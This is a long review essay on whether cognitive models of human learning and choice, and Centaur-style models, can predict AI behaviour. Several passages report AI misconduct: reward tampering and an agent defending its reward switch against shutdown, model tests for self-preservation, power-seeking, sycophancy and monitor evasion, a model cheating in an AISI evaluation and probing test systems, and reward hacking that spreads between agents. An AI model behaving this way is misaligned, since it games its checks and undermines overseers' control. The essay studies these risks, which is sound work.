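Herd and colleagues aren't entirely convinced that judging the future by present goals protects against the switch. People plan this way for only some of their decisions. They also attach value to very general ideas, and because new pleasures have often turned out to be good, "new pleasures are good" may become one of their present goals. Someone who imagines life with the implant may therefore find it attractive now, even though they have never tried anything like it.

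Suppose the agent in the garden world cares about healthy plants, but its present goals also give a value of w to each step spent enjoying a new and easy source of reward. Using the switch is then worth 8.1w, compared with 10 for tending the garden. The agent will use the switch if w is greater than about 1.23, so it only has to value a step of the new reward slightly more than a step of gardening.

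This argument depends on the agent having learned such a general value, and Herd and colleagues offer no experiment showing that artificial agents do. An experimenter could test this by training one group of agents in worlds where unfamiliar objects usually turned out to be rewarding, and another group in worlds where they usually didn't. The experimenter would then describe the switch to both groups in a form they could plan with. If only the first group used the switch, this would be good evidence that agents can generalise from new pleasures to tampering.

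Herd and colleagues also argue that tampering could be dangerous to people. Even an agent with its reward at the maximum would still have a reason to keep the reward coming, and therefore to stop anyone from switching it off. This depends on the agent planning far ahead. An agent that only learned to press a switch by trial and error might not defend the switch at all.

### False inputs

Putting a picture in front of the camera is a different problem, because the reward system still works as its designer intended and the agent has changed only the information that system receives. Herd and colleagues treat this problem separately and point out that fixing an agent's goals and making it predict outcomes doesn't prevent the problem. They see the popularity of video games as at least weak evidence that people are drawn to simulated achievements.

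In the garden world, an agent that judges by its present goals refuses the switch whether its goal is about the garden or the image. If its goal is for the image to show healthy plants, it hangs the picture, because that achieves the goal better than gardening does. It refuses the picture only if its goal is about the garden itself and its model of the world distinguishes the garden from the image.

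An experimenter could find out which goal a trained agent has by offering the switch and the picture in separate tests. If the agent used the picture but not the switch, that would suggest its goal is defined by the image, provided it understood what the switch did. The experimenter should also include a picture that shows the garden as it really is. If the agent hung that one just as often, its goal might just be to hang pictures.

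## How well do these models predict people outside the task they were fitted to?

An experimenter can find out what a simulated agent will do with a new switch or picture by running it. Forecasting is harder, because it means using a model that fits behaviour in one setting to predict behaviour in another. Most of these models describe people, so a natural check is whether they can predict what the same people will do in a new task. A model that can't do this may still show that a failure is possible, but it gives weak grounds for predicting what machines will do.

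### What a good fit proves

Researchers usually tune a model's parameters to minimise the negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −ln p over all the choices a person made, where p is the probability the model gave to each choice. A model that gives each of two options 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives 80% to the option the person chose scores 0.22.

A flexible model can score well on the data it was fitted to just by fitting noise, so researchers test it on data they held back. The held-out data may come from the same people, from new people or from a new task. A model that predicts new people well may still do badly on a new task.

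Two further checks use simulated data. In parameter recovery, a researcher simulates agents with a known learning rate, such as 0.3, fits the model to their choices and checks whether the estimate is close to 0.3. Sometimes the data can't determine the parameters. In the drift-diffusion model, for example, doubling drift, boundary and noise together leaves the predictions unchanged. In model recovery, the researcher simulates data from each of several models, fits all the models to each dataset and checks whether the one that produced the data fits best. Suppose one model learns from reward and another mostly repeats its last choice. If the same option is always better, both may settle on it and make similar choices. Switching the better option halfway through would distinguish them.

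Passing both checks shows that the method would work if people resembled one of the models. It doesn't show that they do.

### The same people in three tasks

Researchers often treat a learning rate as a fixed trait, like height. To test this, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session (*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*). In one task, people learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In another, one of two boxes held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the third, people learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures, and feedback was always accurate.

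The table gives the average parameters from the best model of each task.

| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Forgetting | 0.06 | not in the model | 0.19 |

These values depended more on the task than on the person. The differences make some sense, since people need to learn quickly when a box can switch at any time. The model of the button task also has a separate working memory that can account for much of the fast learning, so "learning rate" probably describes a different process in that model.

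A forecast could be badly wrong if it used a learning rate fitted to a different task. After three unrewarded choices, a value of 1 falls to about 0.05 at the learning rate from the box task, but only to 0.91 at the rate from the button task. A researcher who used people's button-task rate to forecast their choices in the box task would wrongly expect them to perseverate, choosing the wrong box long after the switch.

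People's relative positions carried over slightly better. Those who learned quickly from rewards in the butterfly task tended to do so in each of the other tasks, and those whose choices were more random, or noisier, in the butterfly task tended to be noisier in the others too. But the links were weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in one task was predicted to be at most 0.28 standard deviations above average in another. Neither learning speed nor noise carried over between the box and button tasks, which had the least in common, and forgetting didn't carry over between any of the tasks.

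Poor estimates could have produced the same pattern, so Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that used identical parameters in every task and analyzed their behavior the same way. For these agents, every parameter estimated in one task predicted the same parameter in the other tasks. The predictions were significantly weaker for people, for most parameters and pairs of tasks, so imprecise fitting can't be the whole explanation.

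The learning rate after no reward was the least consistent across tasks. It generally fell with age in the box task and rose with age in the button task. People with a high rate tended to do well in the button task, where a missing reward always meant a mistake, and poorly in the box task, where even the right box was empty a quarter of the time.

### What the classic models miss

A model's parameters may also fail to carry over because the model leaves something out. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) looked for what a classic reinforcement-learning model leaves out by replacing its parts with neural networks one at a time. They used data from a public experiment in which 965 people each chose 150 times among four options whose payoffs drifted. After exclusions, they trained the models on 825 people and tested them on 60 others.

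Letting a network learn the rule for updating values improved the predictions only a little. The learned rule resembled the classic one for options that already had a high value, but options with a low value stayed low whatever reward they gave. The largest gains came from adding memory and a second process that tracked only which options the person had chosen before. A network given only past choices predicted people better than one that learned only from rewards.

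The classic model therefore seems roughly right about how people learn from reward, but it seems to leave out much of what else drives their choices. When the researchers ran it on its own, it learned the task but, unlike the most flexible network, didn't reproduce typical human patterns, such as how many times in a row people pick the same option. The study covered only one task. The flexible networks were also still improving at the largest amount of data, so the gap between them and the classic model may be larger than the study could measure.

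Other kinds of choice show similar gaps. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 risky-choice problems. The network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the network approach much further. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur. For the main test, they held back 10% of the participants from training.

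| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Planning task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments compared. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57% for the cognitive models.

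The gambling task is the most relevant to forecasting. Binz and colleagues took the cognitive model's parameters from a similar task with two options. On the gambling task, which has three, the model scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 for random guessing. The poor score could be due to the parameters or the model itself, and refitting the model to the new task would have helped to separate the two.

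Some of Centaur's margin comes from weak baselines. Each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas Centaur could adjust its predictions to a person's earlier choices. For several memory and reaction tasks, the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes a baseline that records only how often people give each response when a particular response is correct, so outperforming it provides little evidence about theories of memory.

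Classic models can also match Centaur's performance after researchers revise them. In a task where people chose between two products using expert ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simpler model didn't. They used those choices to build a model that combines two rules of thumb, counting positive ratings and trusting the best expert. With parameters fitted to each person, the new model predicted choices as well as Centaur did and was still easy to interpret.

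### Does Centaur take shortcuts?

Critics suspected that Centaur predicts people's choices without using much information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even with no description of the task, and argued that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's successive choices.

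Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it had predicted best. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four, although a model that obeyed the order should have failed. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text.

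The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still showed a participant who regularly pressed other keys. A good predictor should have concluded that this person wasn't following the instruction. Relying on past choices isn't necessarily a trick, since Eckstein and colleagues found in a 2023 study that people's past choices reveal a lot about their next ones.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on smaller models they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, they hid the content of what people saw and the feedback people got, but left the choices in place. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and predicted worse than chance. This is strong evidence that such models need more than the choices. The 75.7% figure may be too high, because the altered text probably also misled the models. A lack of information alone would reduce their predictions to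 chance, not below it.

Their models did worse on new tasks. On familiar experiments, eight of the models scored between 0.51 and 0.54 (lower is better), and even one with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 new experiments, the same eight scored between 0.79 and 1.03. Only three of the fourteen models they trained predicted the new experiments better than the best language model without such training. Performance on familiar tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on new ones.

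### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that a model of people should predict their choices and also behave like them when it runs on its own. Suppose someone chooses the left box 55 times, notices that the coins have moved to the right box, and chooses that one 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but if it ran on its own from the same first choice, it would never switch to the right box.

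Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When the better of two options switched halfway through, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The original Llama adapted better, even though it was worse at predicting each next choice. In a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, a specialised cognitive model predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them. Centaur kept using old rules far more often than people do, and anyone using it to study persistence could easily mistake that tendency for a human trait.

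The two groups disagree about how well Centaur matches people on a gambling task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices didn't affect Centaur the way it affects people. Both could be right, since a model can match people's average exploration without changing how much it explores when people would.

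### Prediction without explanation

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur proposes no mechanism. A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time, but Centaur could learn to predict almost any regular pattern. They also complain that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, which overstates the problem because training adjusted only an added set of about ten per choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that similar outputs don't establish a similar process.

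Bowers and colleagues (2025) add in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's creators hadn't responded to questions about Liu and Ding's results. The closest thing to a reply is Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues' *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), whose authors include three of Centaur's creators and one of its critics. They concede that Centaur differs from people in some ways, but argue that it can still help researchers choose between theories if it correctly reproduces the patterns the theories disagree about.

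An automated system invented and revised theories of how people choose between products, using only Centaur's simulated choices. Researchers then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people choosing each option were off by roughly 14 percentage points, compared with 33 for the better of the two simple rules the system had started from. Theories that the same system had developed from those ten human experiments were off by about 13.

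This is a good result, but it comes from a single run on a task that suited Centaur. The task closely resembled one in Centaur's training data, gave no feedback and had no dependence between trials, so it was unlikely to expose the weaknesses that Namazova and colleagues found.

### Directions and numbers

Qualitative effects may therefore generalize across tasks better than fitted parameter values. In the 2022 study by Eckstein and colleagues, parameter values differed greatly between the three tasks, but in all of them choices became less noisy with age and people with noisier choices did worse. The product theories are also consistent with this idea, since Centaur's choices were accurate enough to guide the search, though not exact.

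Slower choice under conflict may also generalise across tasks. It appeared in several of the experiments described earlier, which used symbols, points and items in working memory. Binz and colleagues also analysed nearly 4 million response times and found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took. However, their measure of fit includes variation that the analysis attributes to groupings in the data, such as stable differences between people, so it doesn't show how much of the slowing came from uncertainty. Many models predict such slowing, so observing it in a new task only weakly supports any one of them.

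An effect can also reverse direction between tasks. The learning rate after no reward rose with age in one task and fell in another, and larger rewards lowered the decision boundary in one experiment described earlier but raised it in another. It seems safer to assume an effect will carry over when the reason for it is also present in the new task.

None of these studies directly compared how well the models predict the direction of an effect in a new task with how well they predict its size. A researcher could do so by fitting the drift-diffusion model to people in one task and recording two predictions before they start a second: that each person will slow down when the options are close in value, and by how many milliseconds. If nearly everyone slowed down but the predicted slowdowns were no more accurate than the group average, that would be much stronger evidence than any available now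 that the models predict direction better than size.

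## Do large language models decide in the ways these models describe?

A language model can resemble a model of human choice in its behaviour, its internal mechanism, or the cause of that mechanism. Evidence for one resemblance is only weak evidence for the others. In the two-step task described earlier, for example, people who plan ahead switch their first choice when a reward follows a rare transition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, an agent needs at least three parts for this task: gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate choices using the task's structure, and a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome.

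A language model that had read enough transcripts of the task could reproduce people's switching without the parts that the decision models describe. Researchers could test for a shared mechanism by interfering with it. People plan less in this task when they have to remember other things at the same time, so a language model that plans in the same way should also plan less then. Even if it does, its planning may have a different origin, because it may have learned to plan by predicting text. The origin matters for prevention because a better reward can't prevent a habit that a model learned from text before any training with reward.

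### Adding up evidence

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence counts equally whenever it arrives. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested whether language models also weigh evidence evenly. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. In the standard version, one letter appeared 22 times and the other 18. A model could solve the task by keeping a running count, adding 1 for one letter and subtracting 1 for the other.

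Each model answered from the same conversation in two ways, directly and after written reasoning. The researchers then estimated how much each position in the series had influenced the answer. In direct answers, the last letters had by far the most influence, and most of the earlier ones had very little. These answers were about as good as guessing, and slightly worse in all but the two easiest conditions. With reasoning, the models did better at every length and difficulty and gave nearly equal weight to every letter.

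The reasoning models therefore weighed evidence much as the drift-diffusion model does, but apparently through a different mechanism. In the transcripts that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them. At the final answer, their attention to the original letters still concentrated on the first and last ones, but some of their attention went to the written counts. This is more like a person counting on paper than one whose preference builds up as evidence comes in. The evidence is not conclusive, because attention doesn't prove influence, and the models may already have had a count that reasoning only helped them use. A better test would be to change the written counts and see whether the answer changes.

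Language models may still be able to keep a running count, despite the poor direct answers. Xue and colleagues cite work that found such a count inside a commercial model, which uses it to predict where a line of text will end. The seven models they tested are also fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active at a time.

In a second experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation, answered directly, and found out after each game whether they had been right. Their answers became worse and more confident, and the last letter influenced them more. The conversation also grew longer with every game, and this may have caused the changes instead of the feedback. A comparison group that played ten games without feedback would help to separate the two explanations.

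*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it. In each game, one of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players pressed buttons between 2 and 15 times and then named the biased one. The 46 people who completed the experiment named it correctly in about 61% of games, compared with 67.8% for a perfect player. The best language models did about as well as the people.

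People and models with extended reasoning had similar success rates but lost points for different reasons. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing less informative buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen. The models lost 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through wrong conclusions. Comparing only success rates would not have shown this difference. Centaur, a model trained on human choices, didn't play like people either and performed near chance.

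Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model with a memory parameter, β. If β is 0, all evidence counts equally. If β is 0.2, evidence from ten rounds ago counts about 14% as much as the latest evidence. If β is −0.2, evidence from round 11 counts about 14% as much as evidence from round 1, so the player sticks to early impressions. Extended reasoning usually moved β closer to 0.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern inside one model, gpt-oss-20b. In an example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then, from about round 11, button A. With high reasoning effort, the model's internal activity moved from a state typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A. With low effort, it stayed near the C state, as the fitted memory parameter predicted. This is suggestive but weak evidence about how the model makes its choices. The researchers used the model's choices both to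 define the two states and to fit the memory parameter, so some agreement was likely however the model reached those choices.

### What the length of reasoning measures

Response times help to distinguish a clear preference from a cautious one. For language models, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, suggest using the length of the written reasoning instead. They asked models from two families to work out which two of 3 to 16 yes-or-no variables determined an outcome. Reasoning grew longer with more variables and more observations. It was also longer when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, a rule that makes it harder to eliminate candidates quickly.

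The models also mostly checked one pair after another when there were few variables, but more often used each observation to rule out pairs when there were many. This looks like a sensible response to difficulty, but another language model classified the methods, and it agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

In the counting task, the length of reasoning was less closely linked to difficulty. Reasoning grew much longer with more letters, but became only slightly shorter when one letter was clearly more frequent. The drift-diffusion model predicts slower decisions when the options are close, but here the length of reasoning may mostly reflect how much material there is to work through. Neither study timed people on the same task, and people counting on paper would probably also take longer over a longer list.

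A model's written reasoning may sometimes come after its decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity to predict whether the models would call an external tool, in some cases before they had written any reasoning. When the researchers shifted this activity toward the opposite decision, the decision flipped in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

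In drift-diffusion terms, such a model starts close to one boundary. But further evidence gradually overcomes a biased start, while reasoning that only justifies an early decision would preserve the bias. In the counting task, reasoning clearly changed the answers. Whether more reasoning corrects a bad inclination or preserves it probably depends on the task, so an experimenter would have to check.

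Comparisons with direct answers need care too, because models may write out their reasoning even when asked for only the answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop models from doing this. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested scored 2.7 points higher with reasoning than when they simply asked it for a direct answer. The gain was 16.0 points when they began the direct answer for the model and cut it off after a few words.

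Xue and colleagues largely avoided this problem by scoring the probabilities that models gave to the permitted answers. Guiomar and colleagues compared high reasoning effort with low effort in eight models. Low effort can still include some reasoning, so they may have underestimated the benefit of reasoning.

### Gates in a small transformer

Gates like those of PBWM are easier to look for in a small network. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on a text version of the letter-and-symbol memory task described earlier. The network again had to compare each symbol with a stored one, but the words "store" and "ignore" replaced the coloured frames, and the names of two memory registers replaced the two kinds of item.

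A transformer keeps all the earlier text available and uses attention, not built-in gates, to select what to read. Attention matches the current item's query against each item's key, which works like a label. A network that solved the task perfectly had learned to use keys as input gates and queries as output gates. In the second layer, items with a "store" instruction received 86.8% of the attention, and items with an "ignore" instruction received 0.4%.

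The researchers also showed that the keys and queries caused the network's answers. They changed a "store" to an "ignore", then inserted only the resulting keys into the otherwise unchanged network. In every test, attention moved away from that item. When they changed only which register the query searched for, the network always used the symbol from the other register. This is strong evidence that the network performs operations similar to PBWM's, at least in this task.

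They then trained 20 more networks that differed only in their random starting connections. Five reached 100% accuracy, and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect networks quickly learned to pass both tests of gating. Many of the less accurate ones failed these tests, with scores as low as 49%. A network can therefore answer nearly every question correctly without clear gates, even in a task designed to require them.

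Gating arises differently in the transformers than in PBWM, although in both cases the task rewards selective storage. PBWM's gates learn from dopamine signals about success and failure, while the transformers learned from the correct answer to every question. A transformer also keeps an ignored symbol in its text, whereas PBWM loses whatever it doesn't let in. Traylor and colleagues' experiments give no evidence that punishment would shut a transformer's gates, as it did in Soni and Frank's simulations. Traylor and colleagues also left tests with more registers or new symbols to later work.

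### Prediction errors in language models

A language model can learn from rewards described in its prompt without any change to its connections. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 3 70B. In one task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again and received a reward. The first choice never brought a reward, so the model could learn which option was better only from later rewards. It often found the best policy within 30 attempts, while the 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance.

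Of three simple models fitted to Llama's choices, the best used the temporal-difference error to learn the value of each action and scored 2,729 (lower is better). A version that considered only immediate reward scored 2,864, a fairly small difference over several thousand choices. A model that only repeated earlier choices did worse than chance.

Researchers trained a second network to break Llama's activity into separate features. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. When they switched it off, Llama earned less and behaved less like the fitted learner. Switching off an unrelated feature did not reduce that resemblance. In a grid world, switching off four features like the first made Llama worse at predicting another agent's moves. These results are evidence that Llama resembles the learner in mechanism as well as behaviour, but they come from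 only one language model and a few simple tasks.

The experiment doesn't show whether Llama was planning. Each choice in the basic task always led to the same place, so there were no rare transitions to distinguish planning from relying on stored values. A planner that knew the layout would have learned the same policy, and the researchers didn't fit a planning model.

They came closer to such a test in a task without reward, where Llama predicted each next place in a random walk through a network of 15 places. Its features correlated much more strongly with the errors of a learner that predicts future visits (0.60) than with the surprise of one that counts transitions (0.18). Llama's "prediction errors" therefore aren't always about reward.

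Llama learned from feedback in its prompt which of a few actions were rewarded, but the seven models in the counting task didn't learn from feedback to weigh letters evenly. The experiments used different models, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it may be easier to learn from feedback which action to repeat than how to do a calculation.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value and prediction error in language models as they solved problems. They defined value as the chance that a model would reach the right answer from its current point. For example, if a new paragraph raises this chance from 40% to 90%, the prediction error is about 0.5. They found that less than 1% of a layer's units were enough to estimate value, and that a similarly small set tracked large prediction errors. They call the first set value neurons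 and the second dopamine neurons.

Before the model began to answer, the value neurons predicted only modestly well whether it would solve the problem. Given one problem that a model would solve and one that it wouldn't, they ranked the two correctly about 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length alone.

Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer had a much larger effect. In one model, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers tested separately, while switching off random units had little effect. In one layer it fell to 1.2%, so the intervention may have damaged more than the model's estimate of its chance of success. Xu and colleagues report factual recall only for the layer with the smallest fall in accuracy, where it remained largely intact. They call the evidence preliminary and note that they may partly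 have selected units that are unusually active.

The name "dopamine neurons" could also mislead. Xu and colleagues showed that the units carry information about progress that researchers can use to choose better reasoning steps. They didn't show that the signal trains the model, as dopamine is thought to train the brain. A model could also estimate its chance of success accurately without being motivated to succeed, as a spectator can estimate who will win a race.

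### Testing for motives

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models for five motives that could lead them to escape human control. These were curiosity that takes a model beyond its assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Their 29 tasks also covered dangerous capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring.

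Sycophancy and favouring AI were the most common motives, with scores of about 0.5 or more in many models. Curiosity was generally low, and the other two varied widely. In three Qwen models whose reasoning could be switched off, reasoning raised the average motive score by 18 to 33%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent with a wrong value chose the wrong action more often when it decided more carefully. But reasoning may also have helped the models understand what they were being prompted to do in a scenario.

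To check the framework, the researchers multiplied the scores for motive, capability and evasion, then compared the result with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A failure meant the model completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. The correlation across models was 0.84, but there were only 13 models, and by a rough calculation the plausible range is about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57.

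These results are stronger evidence for the combined score than for the motives. The correlation could come largely from capability or evasion, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities and very different failure rates. Some scenarios also pushed the model towards the harmful act. In one, the system's instructions told the model to hide a copy of a software exploit before deleting the original, so a model that did this may simply have been following instructions.

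Training one model against its highest-scoring motives lowered its failure rate from 32% to 25%, with little loss of general ability. This is some evidence that whatever the motive tests measure contributes to failures. The training might also have taught the model to refuse suspicious requests, which would reduce failures without changing what it pursues. As with the models that kept feeding one need in *BioBlue*, we can't tell from a behavioural score whether the cause is a learned drive, imitation or obedience. An experimenter could remove the harmful instruction, leave the opportunity to do harm, and see whether the model still took it.

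### Training after imitation

Language models first learn to predict text, much of it written by people. Developers then train these base models further to give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how this further training affects predictions of human behaviour, using 120 base models and their further-trained versions. It compares the probability each model gave to a person's possible choices, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, with what the person did.

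The main test used 10,050 decisions from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games about cooperation and coordination. The base model predicted people's decisions better than its further-trained version in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. Prompt format doesn't explain this, because base models were still the better predictors five times as often when both versions received the same plain text.

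The further-trained models did better in simpler settings, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, they also predicted the first round better, but base models predicted better from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think that further training shifts predictions towards how people should act in theory. This would help when people do act that way, and hurt when they retaliate or respond to the other player's reputation. The results fit this explanation. A general loss of ability is unlikely, since further training improved some predictions. But all the models tested had open weights, and in the multi-round games people played against language models rather than one another.

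A base model probably resembles people because it learned to predict what they write. It could therefore anticipate retaliation without reward or punishment having taught it to retaliate. The comparison also measured the models' predictions of people's choices. To find out what the models themselves would do, researchers would need to have both versions of each model play the same games and record their moves.

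## What can a small brain model predict about a large trained system?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a language model a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made impossible. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This looks like perseveration. The Rubicon model could explain it, because in that model an agent that has committed to a goal keeps going when its reasons to give up are too weak. But a language model that had been given only solvable tasks in training might have behaved the same way without anything like goal engagement.

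Using brain models to predict AI behavior depends on the same causes operating in both brains and AI. Several people have argued that this will be true of advanced AI, though they have different kinds of AI in mind.

### Why brains might be a guide to future AI

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues argued that reasoning from people is appropriate and even crucial for an AI that imitates the essential computations of human thought. They considered such an AI an exception to safety researchers' common warning against reasoning about AI as if it were human. They also suggested that it may need basic social drives to develop its intelligence, and that these drives could help make it friendly. The argument applies only to AI built on the brain's principles and does not establish whether anyone will build it.

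Steven Byrnes, whose proposal to reverse-engineer human instincts inspired the aintelope project, expects that someone will build an AI that works like the brain. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that the cortex learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the innate drives that serve as its reward function. In his view, all human desires, including compassion, come directly or indirectly from those drives. Developers of such an AI will have a slot in their code for a reward function, and nobody yet knows what to put there so that the AI cares whether people live or die. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a program that learns to play games, would act at random forever if its reward were always 0. If he is right about the form future AI will take, toy experiments on what a given reward produces are directly relevant to it.

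Herd, who spent 23 years in O'Reilly's laboratory, now expects a different route. As of 2026, he gives a 50 to 90% chance that the first AI able to take control from people will be a language model with added human-like abilities, namely lasting memory, awareness of its own uncertainty and errors, and executive function, which manages plans and goals. Developers would probably shape its values much as they do now, but Herd thinks the additions would change the result. For example, a model that keeps learning after its release could drift in the ways his 2018 chapter described. Models of gating and goal engagement might then help predict how the added parts behave, even if they are little help with the language model itself.

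Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, makes the broader claim that anything with general intelligence will need internal drives such as curiosity and self-preservation, whatever it is made of, and that we should therefore expect no better behaviour from it than from well-behaved people and trained animals. This would allow some vague forecasts about a trained system even if it shared no mechanism with the brain model. Minai also holds that an agent's values emerge from its dealings with a complex environment and can change with experience. If so, knowing that an agent will have drives isn't enough to predict which will be strongest in a given situation.

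Jacob Cannell proposes to narrow the gap by making the testbed much larger. He thinks deep learning is converging on the brain's design. He would let brain-like agents grow up in simulated societies while human judges rate how far they act in others' interests. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. In the final test, an agent that has gained great power must choose whether to keep that power or die to bring all the others back to life. Cannell expects scores to rise and fall as agents develop, because even altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. One test would therefore not be enough.

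*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight ways in which neuroscience could make AI safer, such as working out the brain's own reward functions or training AI on recordings of brain activity. Most of these would borrow something useful from the brain rather than forecast how an AI will fail. The paper describes many of them as embryonic and warns that simply copying the human brain would reproduce human flaws, including bias and aggression. It therefore recommends copying selected properties, but says it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety. Forecasting AI failures with a small brain model involves the same difficulty, because anyone who leaves something out of the model assumes that it doesn't matter.

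### Learning from text

Byrnes himself gives a clear objection to applying brain models to current AI. He calls language models and reinforcement-learning agents "profoundly different algorithm classes" because language models get most of their abilities by imitating text, and he writes, "You can't extrapolate from one to the other." He uses this to argue that well-behaved chatbots are no reason to worry less about brain-like AI. The same reasoning applies equally in the other direction, so a fault in a brain-like learner would be poor evidence of a fault in a chatbot.

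Minai likewise describes language models as passive and lacking animal drives. A language model has no food level to keep near a set point unless someone puts one in its prompt. Its tendencies come from the text it was trained on and from later training, and even the runaway feeding in *BioBlue* looked more like imitation than a drive for more food.

The difference is smaller for models that developers have trained heavily with reward. For example, o3's growing sensitivity to its grader is what a model of reward learning would predict. Such a model should therefore predict how reward training will change a language model better than it predicts the tendencies the language model already had from text. Forecasts that compare two checkpoints, or two ways of rewarding the same language model, are safer than forecasts about the language model's overall character.

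Experiments on teams of AI agents suggest that a forecast based on reward alone would miss cheating that spreads by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents from six frontier models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Cheating meant passing an automated check without properly doing the task. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated. A reward learner that could learn from others' results would do this too, because the record shows that the cheat was accepted. It should avoid a cheat that the record marks as rejected, but most agents copied those as well. Imitation explains this better than reward learning does, though a rejected cheat may also have given the agents an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had.

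Herd also no longer thinks the framing of the 2017 argument is adequate for making even a fairly human-like AI safe. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the AI probably wouldn't have them. Even if it did, it would not be in the same position as people, who behave well partly because of the society around them. Herd points to slavery and genocide, in which many people with ordinary empathy took part because of false beliefs, self-interest and peer pressure.

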